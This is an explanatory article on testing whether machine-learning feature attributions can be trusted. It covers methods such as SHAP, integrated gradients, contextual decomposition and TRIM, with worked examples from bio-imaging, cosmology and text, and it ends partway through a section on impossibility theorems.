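# Testing whether feature attributions can be trusted in bio-imaging, cosmology and language

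## Feature attributions and what it takes to test one

A feature attribution is a list of scores for how much each feature of an input contributed to one prediction by a machine-learning model. A feature might be a pixel in a microscope image, a word in a film review, or a frequency band in a map of cosmic mass. For images, software usually overlays the scores on the picture as a heatmap. Researchers use attributions because deep neural networks, which often predict best, combine their inputs through too many learned numbers for anyone to work out the reasons for a prediction directly. Doctors, biologists and cosmologists then treat the scores as information about the model, or sometimes about the disease, the cell or the universe. Getting a full set of scores doesn't show that they can be trusted, because the calculation returns one for any model, including a useless one.

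### A worked example

The model $f(a, b) = 2a - b$ has two features. For the input $a = 1$, $b = 3$, it predicts $2 - 3 = -1$. The obvious attribution is $+2$ for $a$ and $-3$ for $b$, which add up to the prediction.

That answer contains a hidden choice. It compares the input with one where both features are zero and the model outputs zero. A reference input of this kind, which stands for a feature being absent, is a baseline. Move the baseline to $a = 1$, $b = 1$, where the model outputs 1, and the attribution becomes 0 for $a$ and $-2$ for $b$, because only $b$ now differs from the baseline. The total is $-2$, which is again the prediction minus the output at the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, write the general condition as

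$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x'),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline. Its name is completeness, and most of the methods they survey aim at it.

The choice of baseline matters for images because a dark patch on a scan may be what the model responds to. An all-zero baseline is a black picture, and a method that measures each pixel by its difference from black will score a black pixel at zero, however heavily the model relied on it.

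In the example, the score of $-3$ for $b$ is what the whole value of $b$ contributes compared with zero. A common mistake is to read it as the effect of raising $b$ by one, which would lower the prediction by only one. Sarpong and Commey list this misreading among several that they found in published applied papers.

### The standard methods

Nine methods come up repeatedly in the tests of attributions.

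- The gradient, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. A picture of gradients is a saliency map. In the example the gradient is 2 for $a$ and $-1$ for $b$, so $a$ ranks first, whereas the scores of $+2$ and $-3$ put $b$ first.
- Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, and gives $+2$ and $-3$.
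- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled. With $g_i(t)$ for the gradient of feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way along that line, the score is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 g_i(t)\, dt.$$

- Guided Backpropagation alters the way software computes a gradient. The computation runs backwards through the network, layer by layer, and passes through ReLU units, which let positive signals through and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backpropagation also throws away negative gradients at those units, so its output is no longer the network's true gradient.
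- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each of many coarse grids $A^k$ responds to some visual pattern. It weights each grid by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, and keeps the positive part of the sum, $\text{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. Software then stretches the result to the size of the image.
- Occlusion covers one part of the input and records how far the prediction falls: $f(x) - f(x \text{ with the part replaced})$.
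- LIME makes many copies of the input with random features masked, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.
- SHAP takes the Shapley value from game theory. Start from the baseline, add the features one at a time, note how much the output changes as feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. With $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present,

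$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(\text{features before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{features before } i) \right].$$

- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and hands it back through the network. Each unit $j$ divides its share $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they fed into it, counting each contribution as the input times its weight. If input $i$ supplied a fraction $p_{ij}$ of what unit $j$ received, it gets that fraction of the unit's share, and its own total is $R_i = \sum_j p_{ij} R_j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer.

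Integrated gradients exists because the plain gradient fails where a model's output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Going from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the gradient at 1 is only about 0.034, so a saliency map would show the feature as nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993. Calculating SHAP exactly takes $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so beyond about 20 features practitioners generally have to approximate it by sampling or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

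On $f = 2a - b$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients, occlusion, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all return $+2$ and $-3$, and so does LIME if its linear fit carries no penalty. The methods no longer all agree when features are multiplied. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients and SHAP give each feature one half. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because removing either one takes the prediction from 1 to 0, so its scores add up to twice the prediction. Neither feature contributes anything without the other. A contribution that features make only jointly is called a feature interaction. Methods differ in how they divide it among the features, so two methods can give different scores for the same prediction without an arithmetic error in either.

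### Two readings of one heatmap

Suppose a hospital trains a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a small code in the corner of the image. The code predicts pneumonia fairly well at this hospital, and the network learns to rely on it. A heatmap for one patient highlights that corner.

The heatmap is evidence that the model used the code, but not that the code matters in the world. The code has nothing to do with lungs, and it would predict nothing in a hospital that used the portable machine for everybody. It is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason that matters.

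The opposite error is also possible: a heatmap could highlight an inflamed part of the lung while the network still relied on the corner. The heatmap would correctly mark a sign of pneumonia but misrepresent how the model made its prediction. This is arguably the more dangerous error, since a radiologist would approve the heatmap.

Both readings fit the definition of interpretable machine learning from the statistician Bin Yu and her co-authors at Berkeley, but only after they revised it. The January preprint, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), defined the field as extracting relevant knowledge about relationships "contained in data". The journal version that October, *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), changed this to relationships "either contained in data or learned by the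 model". The added words cover the needs of an auditor, for whom a network's reliance on a printed code may matter precisely because the code is irrelevant to the disease.

### Predictive accuracy, faithfulness and relevancy

Murdoch and colleagues propose judging an interpretation by three properties. One is predictive accuracy, or how well the model captures the relationships in the data. If the model approximates them poorly, anything extracted from it is unlikely to be accurate either. Predictive accuracy is usually measured on data held back from training. These test data must resemble the population of interest, and Murdoch and colleagues warn that results on patients from one hospital may not carry over to others. An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one class. And if a model changes dramatically when trained on slightly less of the data, nobody should trust interpretations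 of it.

Of these conditions, the first would expose the flaw in the invented network. The network would score well on held-out X-rays from its own hospital because they carry the same code, so the problem would show up only on images from elsewhere.

Their second property, descriptive accuracy, is how well an interpretation method captures what the model has learned. It is more commonly called faithfulness, and an attribution is faithful when it accurately describes what the model computes. Post hoc methods, which analyse a model after training and include all nine above, don't change its predictive accuracy, but they add a second source of error because they can describe the model incorrectly. Such errors are more likely with complex models. Murdoch and colleagues describe a frequent conflict in which a simple model is easier to describe correctly but may predict less well than a complicated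 one.

The third property is relevancy. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. In genomics, for example, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different but mutually consistent accounts of the same model. The purpose also affects how much the other two properties matter. For someone auditing a model for fairness, faithfulness can matter more than predictive accuracy, since even a poor model can discriminate and the auditor has to find out how.

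An attribution only has to be faithful to support the claim that the model used a feature. To support the claim that the feature matters in the world, the model must also describe the world accurately in the population where the finding will be used. Even then, the finding is an association. A cough, for example, helps predict pneumonia but does not cause it. Murdoch and colleagues state that interpretation techniques cannot verify whether a relationship is causal. At best, the techniques suggest causes that researchers then have to test with causal methods and experiments.

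Plausibility, how reasonable an attribution looks to a person, is rightly absent from their list because it measures neither the fit of the model to the data nor the fit of the attribution to the model. The heatmap on the inflamed lung was highly plausible but unfaithful, while the faithful heatmap, the one on the corner, looked implausible. Plausibility is easy to mistake for relevancy because both involve a human audience, but a scientist may learn most from an attribution that looks wrong at first and turns out to be right.

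In practice, people often confuse faithfulness with plausibility. Sarpong and Commey credit Jacovi and Goldberg with distinguishing the two and with arguing that work on language models often conflates them. The same confusion affects image benchmarks that score a heatmap by its overlap with a region an annotator has drawn. Sarpong and Commey point out that a method can reach perfect overlap even when the model relies on pixels outside the region.

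### What counts as a reality check

The term "reality check" comes from *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021), a chapter in which the same Berkeley group tried out its own methods. These include contextual decomposition, which scores groups of features, and TRIM, which scores transformed features such as frequency bands. Singh, Ha and Yu use the word "interpretation" only on the assumption that the technique behind it has passed some reality check, meaning that it "faithfully captures some notion of reality". "Some notion" is vague, so a stricter definition is more useful, in which a reality check is any test whose result could show that an attribution misdescribes the model or the world.

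By that standard, some kinds of check in the chapter are considerably stronger than others. Singh and colleagues call predictive accuracy the most common form. It tests the model, and we can learn little about the world from a model that fails it. But it does not test the attribution, because replacing every heatmap with random noise would leave the accuracy on held-out data unchanged.

In a follow-up experiment, a researcher gathers new data to test whether the relationship that the attribution pointed to holds up. This gives the most direct evidence about the world, but weaker evidence about the model, since an attribution can point to a real relationship that the model never used.

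Attributions can also be checked against domain knowledge, and the chapter relies heavily on this. Specialists in cell biology and cosmology judge whether the important features agree with what their field has established. The risk is that experts will accept an attribution because it looks plausible, in which case the inflamed-lung heatmap would pass. The check is stronger when the experts state beforehand what a correct attribution would show, so that the result can contradict them.

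The chapter also includes a study in which people saw attributions from two models and had to pick the more accurate model. This tests whether attributions help someone do a task, which is closer to relevancy than to faithfulness.

Singh and colleagues call simulation a "weaker form" of reality check, provided that it captures reality well. A researcher writes a simple process for generating data, produces a large amount of it, trains a model on it, and checks whether the attributions recover the features that the process used. The model has to be powerful enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the model to predict almost perfectly. Otherwise, attributions that don't match those features might still correctly describe a model that never learned the process.

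In a simulation, researchers invent the data and the rule that sets the labels. In one of their own simulations, they drew every feature independently from a normal distribution and let a single frequency determine the label. In real images, neighbouring pixels tend to resemble each other, and a model can often get the same information from several places. A method that does well on independent features may fail on correlated ones, and this simulation would not show it.

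The ranking seems right for claims about the world, but it somewhat underrates simulation as a test of faithfulness. Simulation is the only check on their list where the researcher knows from the start which features produced the label. If a model predicts almost perfectly and a method misses the deciding feature, it is hard to blame anything but the method. Success on simulated data applies to real data only to the extent that the two are similar.

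Evidence on whether attributions can be trusted comes from several kinds of work. Theorists prove limits on what any attribution method can deliver. Experimenters scramble a model's weights or its training labels and see whether the attribution changes. They also plant features whose correct scores they know, or delete and disturb parts of the input and measure the effect on the prediction. Biologists, doctors and cosmologists compare attributions with findings from their own fields, and psychologists and computer scientists give attributions to people making decisions. Some researchers also retrain or replace a model based on its attributions. Singh (2022) calls this step important and often overlooked in evaluating an interpretation method, in *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning*.

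## Scoring groups of features and transformed inputs

The nine standard methods score each word or pixel separately, so they can't represent some of what a network computes. For example, a sentiment model, which predicts whether a text is favourable, may have learned that in "not very good", "very" strengthens "good" and "not" reverses what follows it. Its scores might be −3 for "not" and +1 each for "very" and "good", a total of −1. A cruder model that treats "not" as a very negative word and just adds up the words could have the same scores. The two models would disagree about "not bad", but these three scores wouldn't show that.

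Word scores can also have a surprising sign. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "not interesting", where occlusion assigns "interesting" a negative score because removing the word makes the sentence less negative. The score correctly describes the word's effect in that sentence, but a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model treats "interesting" as unfavourable in general.

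A single pixel in an image often means nothing by itself. Cosmologists train networks on maps of the mass in the universe to estimate quantities such as its total density of matter. *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology* (Singh, Ha and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated maps of 256 × 256 pixels, or 65,536 features. Neighbouring pixels tend to be correlated. A clump of matter can also appear anywhere, so a pixel in one map has no particular connection with the pixel at the same position in another. Cosmologists traditionally describe such maps by their power spectrum, which records how strongly the mass varies at each scale. A pixel heatmap could be perfectly faithful to the network without showing which scales the network used.

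Yu's group uses contextual decomposition (CD) and TRIM (short for "transformation importance") to avoid these problems in its studies of cells, sky maps and text. It also uses agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which searches for groups of features worth scoring.

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, devised CD for LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep updating an internal memory. The user picks a group of features, such as a phrase. CD then repeats the network's calculation and splits each intermediate result into two parts. One part, $\beta$, is meant to come from the group alone. The other, $\gamma$, is everything else, including any joint effect of the group and the features outside it. At the end,

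$$g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x),$$

where $g(x)$ is the score the network gives a class before converting it into a probability. The group's CD score is $\beta(x)$.

An LSTM controls its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers. If a gate has the value $a + b$ and multiplies $c + d$, and only $a$ and $c$ come from the phrase, then

$$(a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd.$$

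CD puts $ac$ into $\beta$ and the other three products into $\gamma$. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, on which the standard methods disagreed, this rule scores each feature 0 alone and the pair 1, so it attributes the whole output to the interaction.

Curved functions such as tanh are harder, because there is no single correct way to divide $\tanh(y_1 + y_2)$ between its two terms. Murdoch and colleagues average over the orders in which the terms could arrive, much as SHAP does. With two terms, the share of $y_1$ is

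$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right].$$

There are never more than four terms, so averaging them takes little compute. Murdoch and colleagues always added the bias (a learned constant) first because this improved the results, and they left one gate undivided because splitting it did not help. In a review containing "used to be my favorite", their method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

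Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions*, extended CD to image networks and other architectures, with a rule for each type of layer. A linear layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and adds a bias $b$. The weights can act on the two parts from the previous layer separately, which gives $\beta' = W\beta_{i-1}$ and $\gamma' = W\gamma_{i-1}$. The bias belongs to neither, so CD shares it out in proportion to their sizes. With $q = |\beta'| / (|\beta'| + |\gamma'|)$ for the group's fraction, the parts after layer $i$ are

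$$\beta_i = \beta' + q\,b, \qquad \gamma_i = \gamma' + (1 - q)\,b.$$

At a ReLU, the group's part goes through by itself and $\gamma$ takes whatever is left of the true output:

$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}),$$

$$\gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}).$$

At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest of several values, CD uses the $\beta$ and $\gamma$ of the value the network kept for the full input. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one ordinary prediction.

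A ReLU unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and a bias of 0.3 outputs $\text{ReLU}(2 - 1 + 0.3) = 1.3$.

- For the first input alone, the weighted parts are 2 from the group and −1 from the rest. The group therefore gets two thirds of the bias, or 0.2. The ReLU leaves the total of 2.2 unchanged.
- For the second input alone, the group's part is −1 plus one third of the bias, which makes −0.9. The ReLU turns this into 0.
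- For the pair, the group's part is 1 plus the entire bias, so its score is 1.3.

The interaction is the pair's score minus the two separate scores, $1.3 - 2.2 - 0 = -0.9$.

Gradient times input gives 2 for the first input and −1 for the second, whereas CD gives the second input 0. Neither score is a mistake. By itself, the second input can only push the unit below zero, where a ReLU outputs zero. When the first input is present, the second reduces the output. Gradient times input counts that reduction as the second input's own contribution, while CD counts it as an interaction. The −1 better predicts the effect of slightly increasing the second input here, but the CD scores better show whether the second input can produce any output without the first.

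Singh, Murdoch and Yu first extended the averaging rule from LSTMs, but the result did poorly on deep image networks. They then chose to share out the bias and to pass $\beta$ through the ReLU alone. With the averaging rule, the unit above would have scores of 1.65 and −0.65, with 0.3 left over for the bias. The pair would score 1.0, the sum of the two, so the interaction of −0.9 would disappear even though the unit and its inputs are the same.

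The evidence for the two changes was mostly visual. Singh and colleagues found that sharing out the bias made the heatmaps less noisy, and that the new ReLU rule stopped scores from becoming enormous in areas that shouldn't have influenced the prediction. The changes made little difference on smaller networks for text and handwritten digits. The enormous scores were a good reason to suspect the old rules, but choosing rules because the heatmaps look sensible favors plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Showing that CD is faithful therefore requires tests where the correct scores are known.

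### Searching for groups with ACD

CD scores any group of features the user chooses, but there are far too many groups to try them all. A 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases and more than a million possible sets of words. ACD, from the same 2018 paper, builds a hierarchy of groups from the bottom up.

1. Compute the CD score of every feature, and put the features in a queue with the highest score first.
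2. Take out the highest-scoring group, together with any others that come close to it, and add them to the hierarchy. A parameter sets how close they must be, and Singh and colleagues fixed it at 95 for images and 90 for text.
3. For each group just added, form new candidates by attaching one neighbour, which is an adjacent word or an adjacent pixel.
4. Give each candidate a joining score, equal to its CD score minus the CD score of the group it grew from, and put it in the queue.
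5. Go back to step 2. For sentiment, stop when every word is in. For images, stop after a set number of rounds and merge the remaining patches one at a time.

Suppose "good" has a CD score of 1.0 and "very good" has 1.8. "Good" enters the hierarchy first, and "very good" then goes into the queue with a joining score of 0.8. The top of the finished hierarchy is the whole sentence, whose CD score is the network's output. For photographs, Singh and colleagues started from a 14-by-14 grid of patches because single pixels would have taken too much computing.

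They call the joining score an interaction score, but as described in step 4 it isn't quite one, because it subtracts the original group's score but not the score of the feature being added. In the worked unit, attaching the first input to the second has a joining score of $1.3 - 0 = 1.3$, even though their interaction is −0.9. A strongly positive word could therefore join a phrase because of its own score, without interacting with anything in the phrase. In the 2021 chapter, Singh and colleagues define the interaction score between two groups using the scores of the "original groups", in the plural, which seems to subtract both. The two versions can produce different hierarchies, so anyone using ACD should check which one their software computes.

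The hierarchy can show where a prediction goes wrong. In one film review that an LSTM wrongly classified as positive, ACD found a positive phrase, "a great ensemble cast", and a longer negative one about the film failing to rise above the ordinary. ACD gave both phrases scores with the right sign, and the error appeared only when they were combined. In a photograph that a network labelled "puck", the score for that class rose clearly above the others only after ACD merged a patch containing the puck with one showing a player's skates. Singh and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples are weaker evidence than the paper's experiment with users.

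### Scoring transformed inputs with TRIM

TRIM puts a change of coordinates in front of a trained model. Let $T$ be a transformation that turns the input $x$ into new features $s = T(x)$. For an image, $T$ could be the Fourier transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. If $T$ is invertible, then $x = T^{-1}(s)$, and the function

$$f' = f \circ T^{-1}$$

takes the frequencies, converts them back into pixels and runs the original model. Its predictions are the same as before, and the model needs no retraining. Any attribution method can then score the inputs of $f'$, which are frequencies.

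Suppose a model takes a two-pixel image and computes $f = x_1 - x_2$. At $(3, 1)$ the output is 2, and gradient times input gives the pixels scores of 3 and −1. The same image can be described by half the sum of its pixels, $s_+ = (x_1 + x_2)/2 = 2$, and half their difference, $s_- = (x_1 - x_2)/2 = 1$. Since $x_1 = s_+ + s_-$ and $x_2 = s_+ - s_-$, the model written in these coefficients is $f' = 2s_-$. The sum coefficient now scores 0 and the difference coefficient scores 2. Both pairs of scores add up to the output, but only the second makes it obvious that the output depends on contrast and not on overall brightness.

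To score a group of transformed features, the user supplies a mask $M$, with a 1 for each feature in the group and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying $T(x)$ by the mask, element by element, keeps only that group, and $T^{-1}$ converts the result into an image:

$$\tilde{x} = T^{-1}(M \odot T(x)).$$

When the mask selects the difference coefficient, $\tilde{x} = (1, -1)$ and the remainder of the input is $(2, 2)$. CD uses these as the starting values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, then carries them through the network by its usual rules. Each pixel is now split between the two parts, which CD allows because its rules only require $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to add up to the real input. Singh and colleagues used TRIM with CD on sky maps. TRIM also works with other methods, and they used it with integrated gradients to score the frequencies in recordings of urban sounds.

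Some useful transformations lose information. A topic model, for instance, summarises the word counts of an article by a small number of topics, from which nobody could recover every count. The reconstruction then differs from $x$ by a residual,

$$r = x - T^{-1}(T(x)),$$

where $T^{-1}$ is now only the best available way back. Suppose that in the two-pixel example we keep just the sum coefficient. The reconstruction is $(2, 2)$, for which the model outputs 0 instead of 2. Adding the residual of $(1, -1)$ back in, so that the function becomes $f'(s) = f(T^{-1}(s) + r)$, restores the correct prediction. In the chapter, Singh and colleagues explain that without the residual a gradient method might evaluate the model at an input unlike its training data.

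The residual keeps the model at the right input, but it can't supply information that the transformation discarded. The sum coefficient still scores 0 in this example, and no feature on the list accounts for the prediction of 2. It is therefore worth checking how much of a prediction depends on the residual before interpreting the other scores. This matters for the text example in the 2020 paper, where a network trained on word counts classified fake news with 94.8% accuracy. Singh and colleagues scored topics instead of words on 4,160 articles that the network correctly labelled as fake. The topic with the highest average score included "clinton" and "emails". Topic scores are easier to read than thousands of word scores, but they can only reveal patterns that match the topics.

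### Objections to contextual decomposition

If $\beta$ really came from the phrase alone, a phrase would have the same score in every sentence. Jin and colleagues call this property context independence and show that neither version of CD has it. In the averaging rule for LSTMs, the formula for a phrase's share includes $\gamma$. In the later version, $\gamma$ affects how much of the bias the phrase gets. (Max-pooling is another route, since the value that the network keeps depends on the full input.)

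How much this matters depends heavily on the rule. If the second input in the worked unit rises from 1 to 4 while the first stays at 2, the first input's score falls only from 2.2 to 2.1 under the later rules, but from 1.65 to 1.0 under the averaging rule. So the change that Singh, Murdoch and Yu made for image networks also removes most of the dependence on context in this unit, although small differences could build up over many layers.

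Jin and colleagues propose measuring a phrase $p$ in many contexts. They use a language model to sample replacements for the $N$ words around the phrase, record how far the prediction falls when they mask the phrase, and take the average:

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[ s(x_c) - s(x_c \text{ without } p) \right].$$

Here $s$ is the model's output and $x_c$ is the sentence with the sampled context $c$. To score "very" in "The film is very interesting" with one word of context on each side, they would replace "is" and "interesting" with other words. Their sampling and occlusion algorithm applies this to the model as a whole, while sampling and contextual decomposition does similar averaging at each activation function inside the network. They report that both algorithms beat earlier methods in automatic and human evaluations, on LSTMs and on BERT, an early transformer. But when $N$ is small,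 the rest of the sentence still affects the score. The score also depends on a second model, which supplies the replacement words.

Whether a score should be independent of context depends on the question. To measure how much combining two phrases adds, we need a score for each phrase that doesn't already reflect the other. But an auditor reviewing one decision wants to know how a phrase affected the prediction for that particular sentence, and an average over substitute sentences partly reflects predictions for inputs the model was never actually given to decide.

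*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) makes the related criticism that CD only approximates the effect of particular words because they interact nonlinearly. One source of error is how CD divides credit between the words and their interactions. The equation $g(x) = \beta(x) + \gamma(x)$ holds exactly for any division, so it doesn't show that CD's division is correct. For example, for the first input of the unit, $2.2 - 0.9$ and $1.65 - 0.35$ both equal 1.3.

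CD also has a baseline of zero, although the user doesn't choose it. Under the later rules, $\beta$ travels through the network almost as if every feature outside the group were zero. Running the unit on $(2, 0)$ gives 2.3, while the CD score is 2.2, and the difference is the bias assigned to the other input. Singh and colleagues compared CD with this kind of calculation on an image network and found that the two were similar in the early layers but differed in later ones. If a group's pixels are all zero, its $\beta$ starts at 0 and stays there through every linear, ReLU and max-pooling layer, however much the network depends on those pixels. CD is therefore no better than an all-zero baseline at scoring a dark patch on a scan, if zero stands for black.

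### Rival ways to score interactions

Archipelago, by Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, needs only the outputs of a model, so it works on any architecture. Its scoring half, ArchAttribute, puts the real values of a group $I$ into an otherwise empty input and subtracts the output at the baseline $x'$:

$$\phi(I) = f(x_I + x'_{\text{rest}}) - f(x').$$

To score "very bad" in "not very bad", it replaces "not" with a blank and compares the result with three blanks.

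The other half, ArchDetect, looks for features that interact. For each pair, it runs the model with both features at their real values, with only one of them, with only the other, and with neither, and computes

$$\delta = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}).$$

If $\delta$ is zero, the features' effects simply add together. ArchDetect computes $\delta$ once with all the other features at their real values and once with them at the baseline, then averages the squares. It merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, which is manageable because the method ignores mixtures of real and baseline values among the other features. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu therefore have to assume that no large interaction depends on a particular mixture.

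A group's score and its interaction can have opposite signs. If "bad" and "awful" each score −1 and together score −1.5, the group's score is negative but the interaction is +0.5, because the second word adds less than the first. Tsang and colleagues criticise other methods for displaying the positive number as the attribution of two negative words. CD avoids that problem by giving the group its own score. Tsang and colleagues also object that CD's scores for separate groups fail completeness. In the worked unit, the separate scores add up to 2.2, but the whole output is 1.3. This objection seems weak if the user also looks at the interaction of −0.9, which accounts for the difference. Archipelago itself achieves completeness only after merging the features that interact.

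Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect on four functions of 40 features with known interactions. It ranked the pairs of features perfectly on all four, while the methods they compared it with either did little better than chance on three of them or couldn't run. However, they had designed those three functions around the contexts that ArchDetect examines. On film reviews, they took the highest and lowest 10% of each method's phrase scores and compared them with sentiment labels from people. The correlation was 0.836 for ArchAttribute, 0.794 for sampling and occlusion, and 0.742 for sampling and contextual decomposition. These correlations measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a method that faithfully reflected BERT's errors would have agreed less with the labels.

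Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applies integrated gradients twice. The first pass gives feature $i$ a score $\phi_i(x)$, which is itself a function of the input. The second pass works out how much feature $j$ contributed to that score. With a zero baseline and two different features,

$$\Gamma_{ij} = x_i x_j \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 uv\, \frac{\partial^2 f(uvx)}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\, du\, dv.$$

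All these terms, including a main effect $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature, add up to the change in the prediction. Janizek and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that responds when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated gradients gives the same scores when both are off as when both are on. Integrated Hessians separates the two cases, because a negative interaction cancels the features' individual effects when both are on.

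Two models disagreed about the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, predicted positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A convolutional network predicted negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including one between "movie" and "bad". It would have been much harder to see from word scores alone that only the transformer had learned the negation.

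Integrated Hessians only handles pairs, and it fails on unmodified ReLU networks because their second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, the smooth function $\frac{1}{c}\log(1 + e^{cz})$, without retraining the network. The user has to choose $c$, which controls how sharply the function bends. Even without a ReLU, the method assigns part of a joint effect to the individual features. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, the two cross terms total one half, and each feature gets a main effect of one quarter although neither has any effect alone.

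The worked unit shows how much these definitions differ. Methods that need a baseline use zero, and the Integrated Hessians figures assume a SoftPlus close to the original ReLU.

| Method | First input | Second input | Pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| CD, averaging rule | 1.65 | −0.65 | 1 | 0 |
| CD, later rules | 2.2 | 0 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Archipelago | 2 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.7 |
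| Integrated Hessians | about 2 | about −1 | about 1 | about 0 |

The second input affects the output differently when the first is present. It lowers the output by 0.3 without the first input and by 1 with it, and Archipelago's score of −0.7 is the difference between these effects. The averaging rule misses this interaction because it splits the joint effect between the two inputs. Integrated Hessians misses it because the sum inside the ReLU only goes from 0.3 to 1.3 on the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, so it never reaches the bend where the interaction arises. A report that two features don't interact therefore means little unless it names the method.

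### Extending CD to transformers

Janizek and colleagues noted in 2020 that CD was not straightforward to apply to self-attention, the central operation of transformers. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, supplied the missing rules and named the result CD-T. In self-attention, each word has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The network compares one word's query with the keys of the words it can attend to, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1 (the softmax function), and uses the weights to average the values. CD-T computes the group's part of each step from the group alone:

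$$\beta_{\text{match}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{key}}^\top \beta_{\text{query}}}{\sqrt{d}},$$

$$\beta_{\text{weights}} = \text{softmax}(\beta_{\text{match}}),$$

$$\beta_{\text{output}} = \beta_{\text{weights}}\, \beta_{\text{value}},$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. Everything else goes into $\gamma$.

The softmax rule is debatable. Suppose a word outside the group has a query that matches the key of a word inside it, and 0.9 of the attention goes to the inside word. The match depends on both words, so none of it enters $\beta_{\text{match}}$. If $\beta_{\text{match}}$ is zero for all four words in a sentence, the softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. The group is then credited with 0.25 of the inside word's value, and the other 0.65 goes to $\gamma$. This follows CD's principle of keeping joint effects out of $\beta$, but the 0.25 comes from the sentence's length, not from anything the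 network learned. Jin and colleagues avoided splitting the softmax in their own version.

Hsu and colleagues also changed what CD scores, from parts of the input to the effect of one internal component on another. They aim to find circuits, the small sets of components that a model uses for a particular task. The components are mostly attention heads, the parallel units that carry out self-attention. The starting $\beta$ is usually the difference between a component's activity and its average over a set of examples, so the average is the baseline.

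Other researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for the three tasks used to test CD-T. One task was to identify which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% means that every head in the manual circuit ranks above every other head, CD-T averaged 97%. It took seconds, while ACDC, an established method, often took hours and did no better. CD-T also found circuits that fully reproduced the original model's behaviour with fewer components than the rival methods needed. That result is arguably better evidence than the 97%, because people may have overlooked a head when working out the manual circuits, and ranking that head highly would lower CD-T's score even if the model relied on it.

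## What mathematics rules out

Designers of attribution methods often start with properties that scores should have, then look for a formula that satisfies them. Two of the most popular properties are completeness and linearity. Scores that have both cannot be used to answer some of the questions people most often have about a model.

Completeness, the condition that the scores add up to the prediction minus the output at the baseline, takes a slightly different form for some methods. The usual form of SHAP averages over many baseline inputs, often taken from the training data, so its scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. Linearity, as the theorem below uses the word, is about models without interactions. If a model has the form

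$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

then feature $i$ must get the score it would have if $f_i$ were the entire model. For $f = 2a - b$, the score of $a$ may depend on $2a$ but not on $-b$. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model is smooth enough along the path from baseline to input.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the model behaves when that feature changes slightly. They proved that, for a rich enough set of models, no way of reading the scores of a complete and linear method is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

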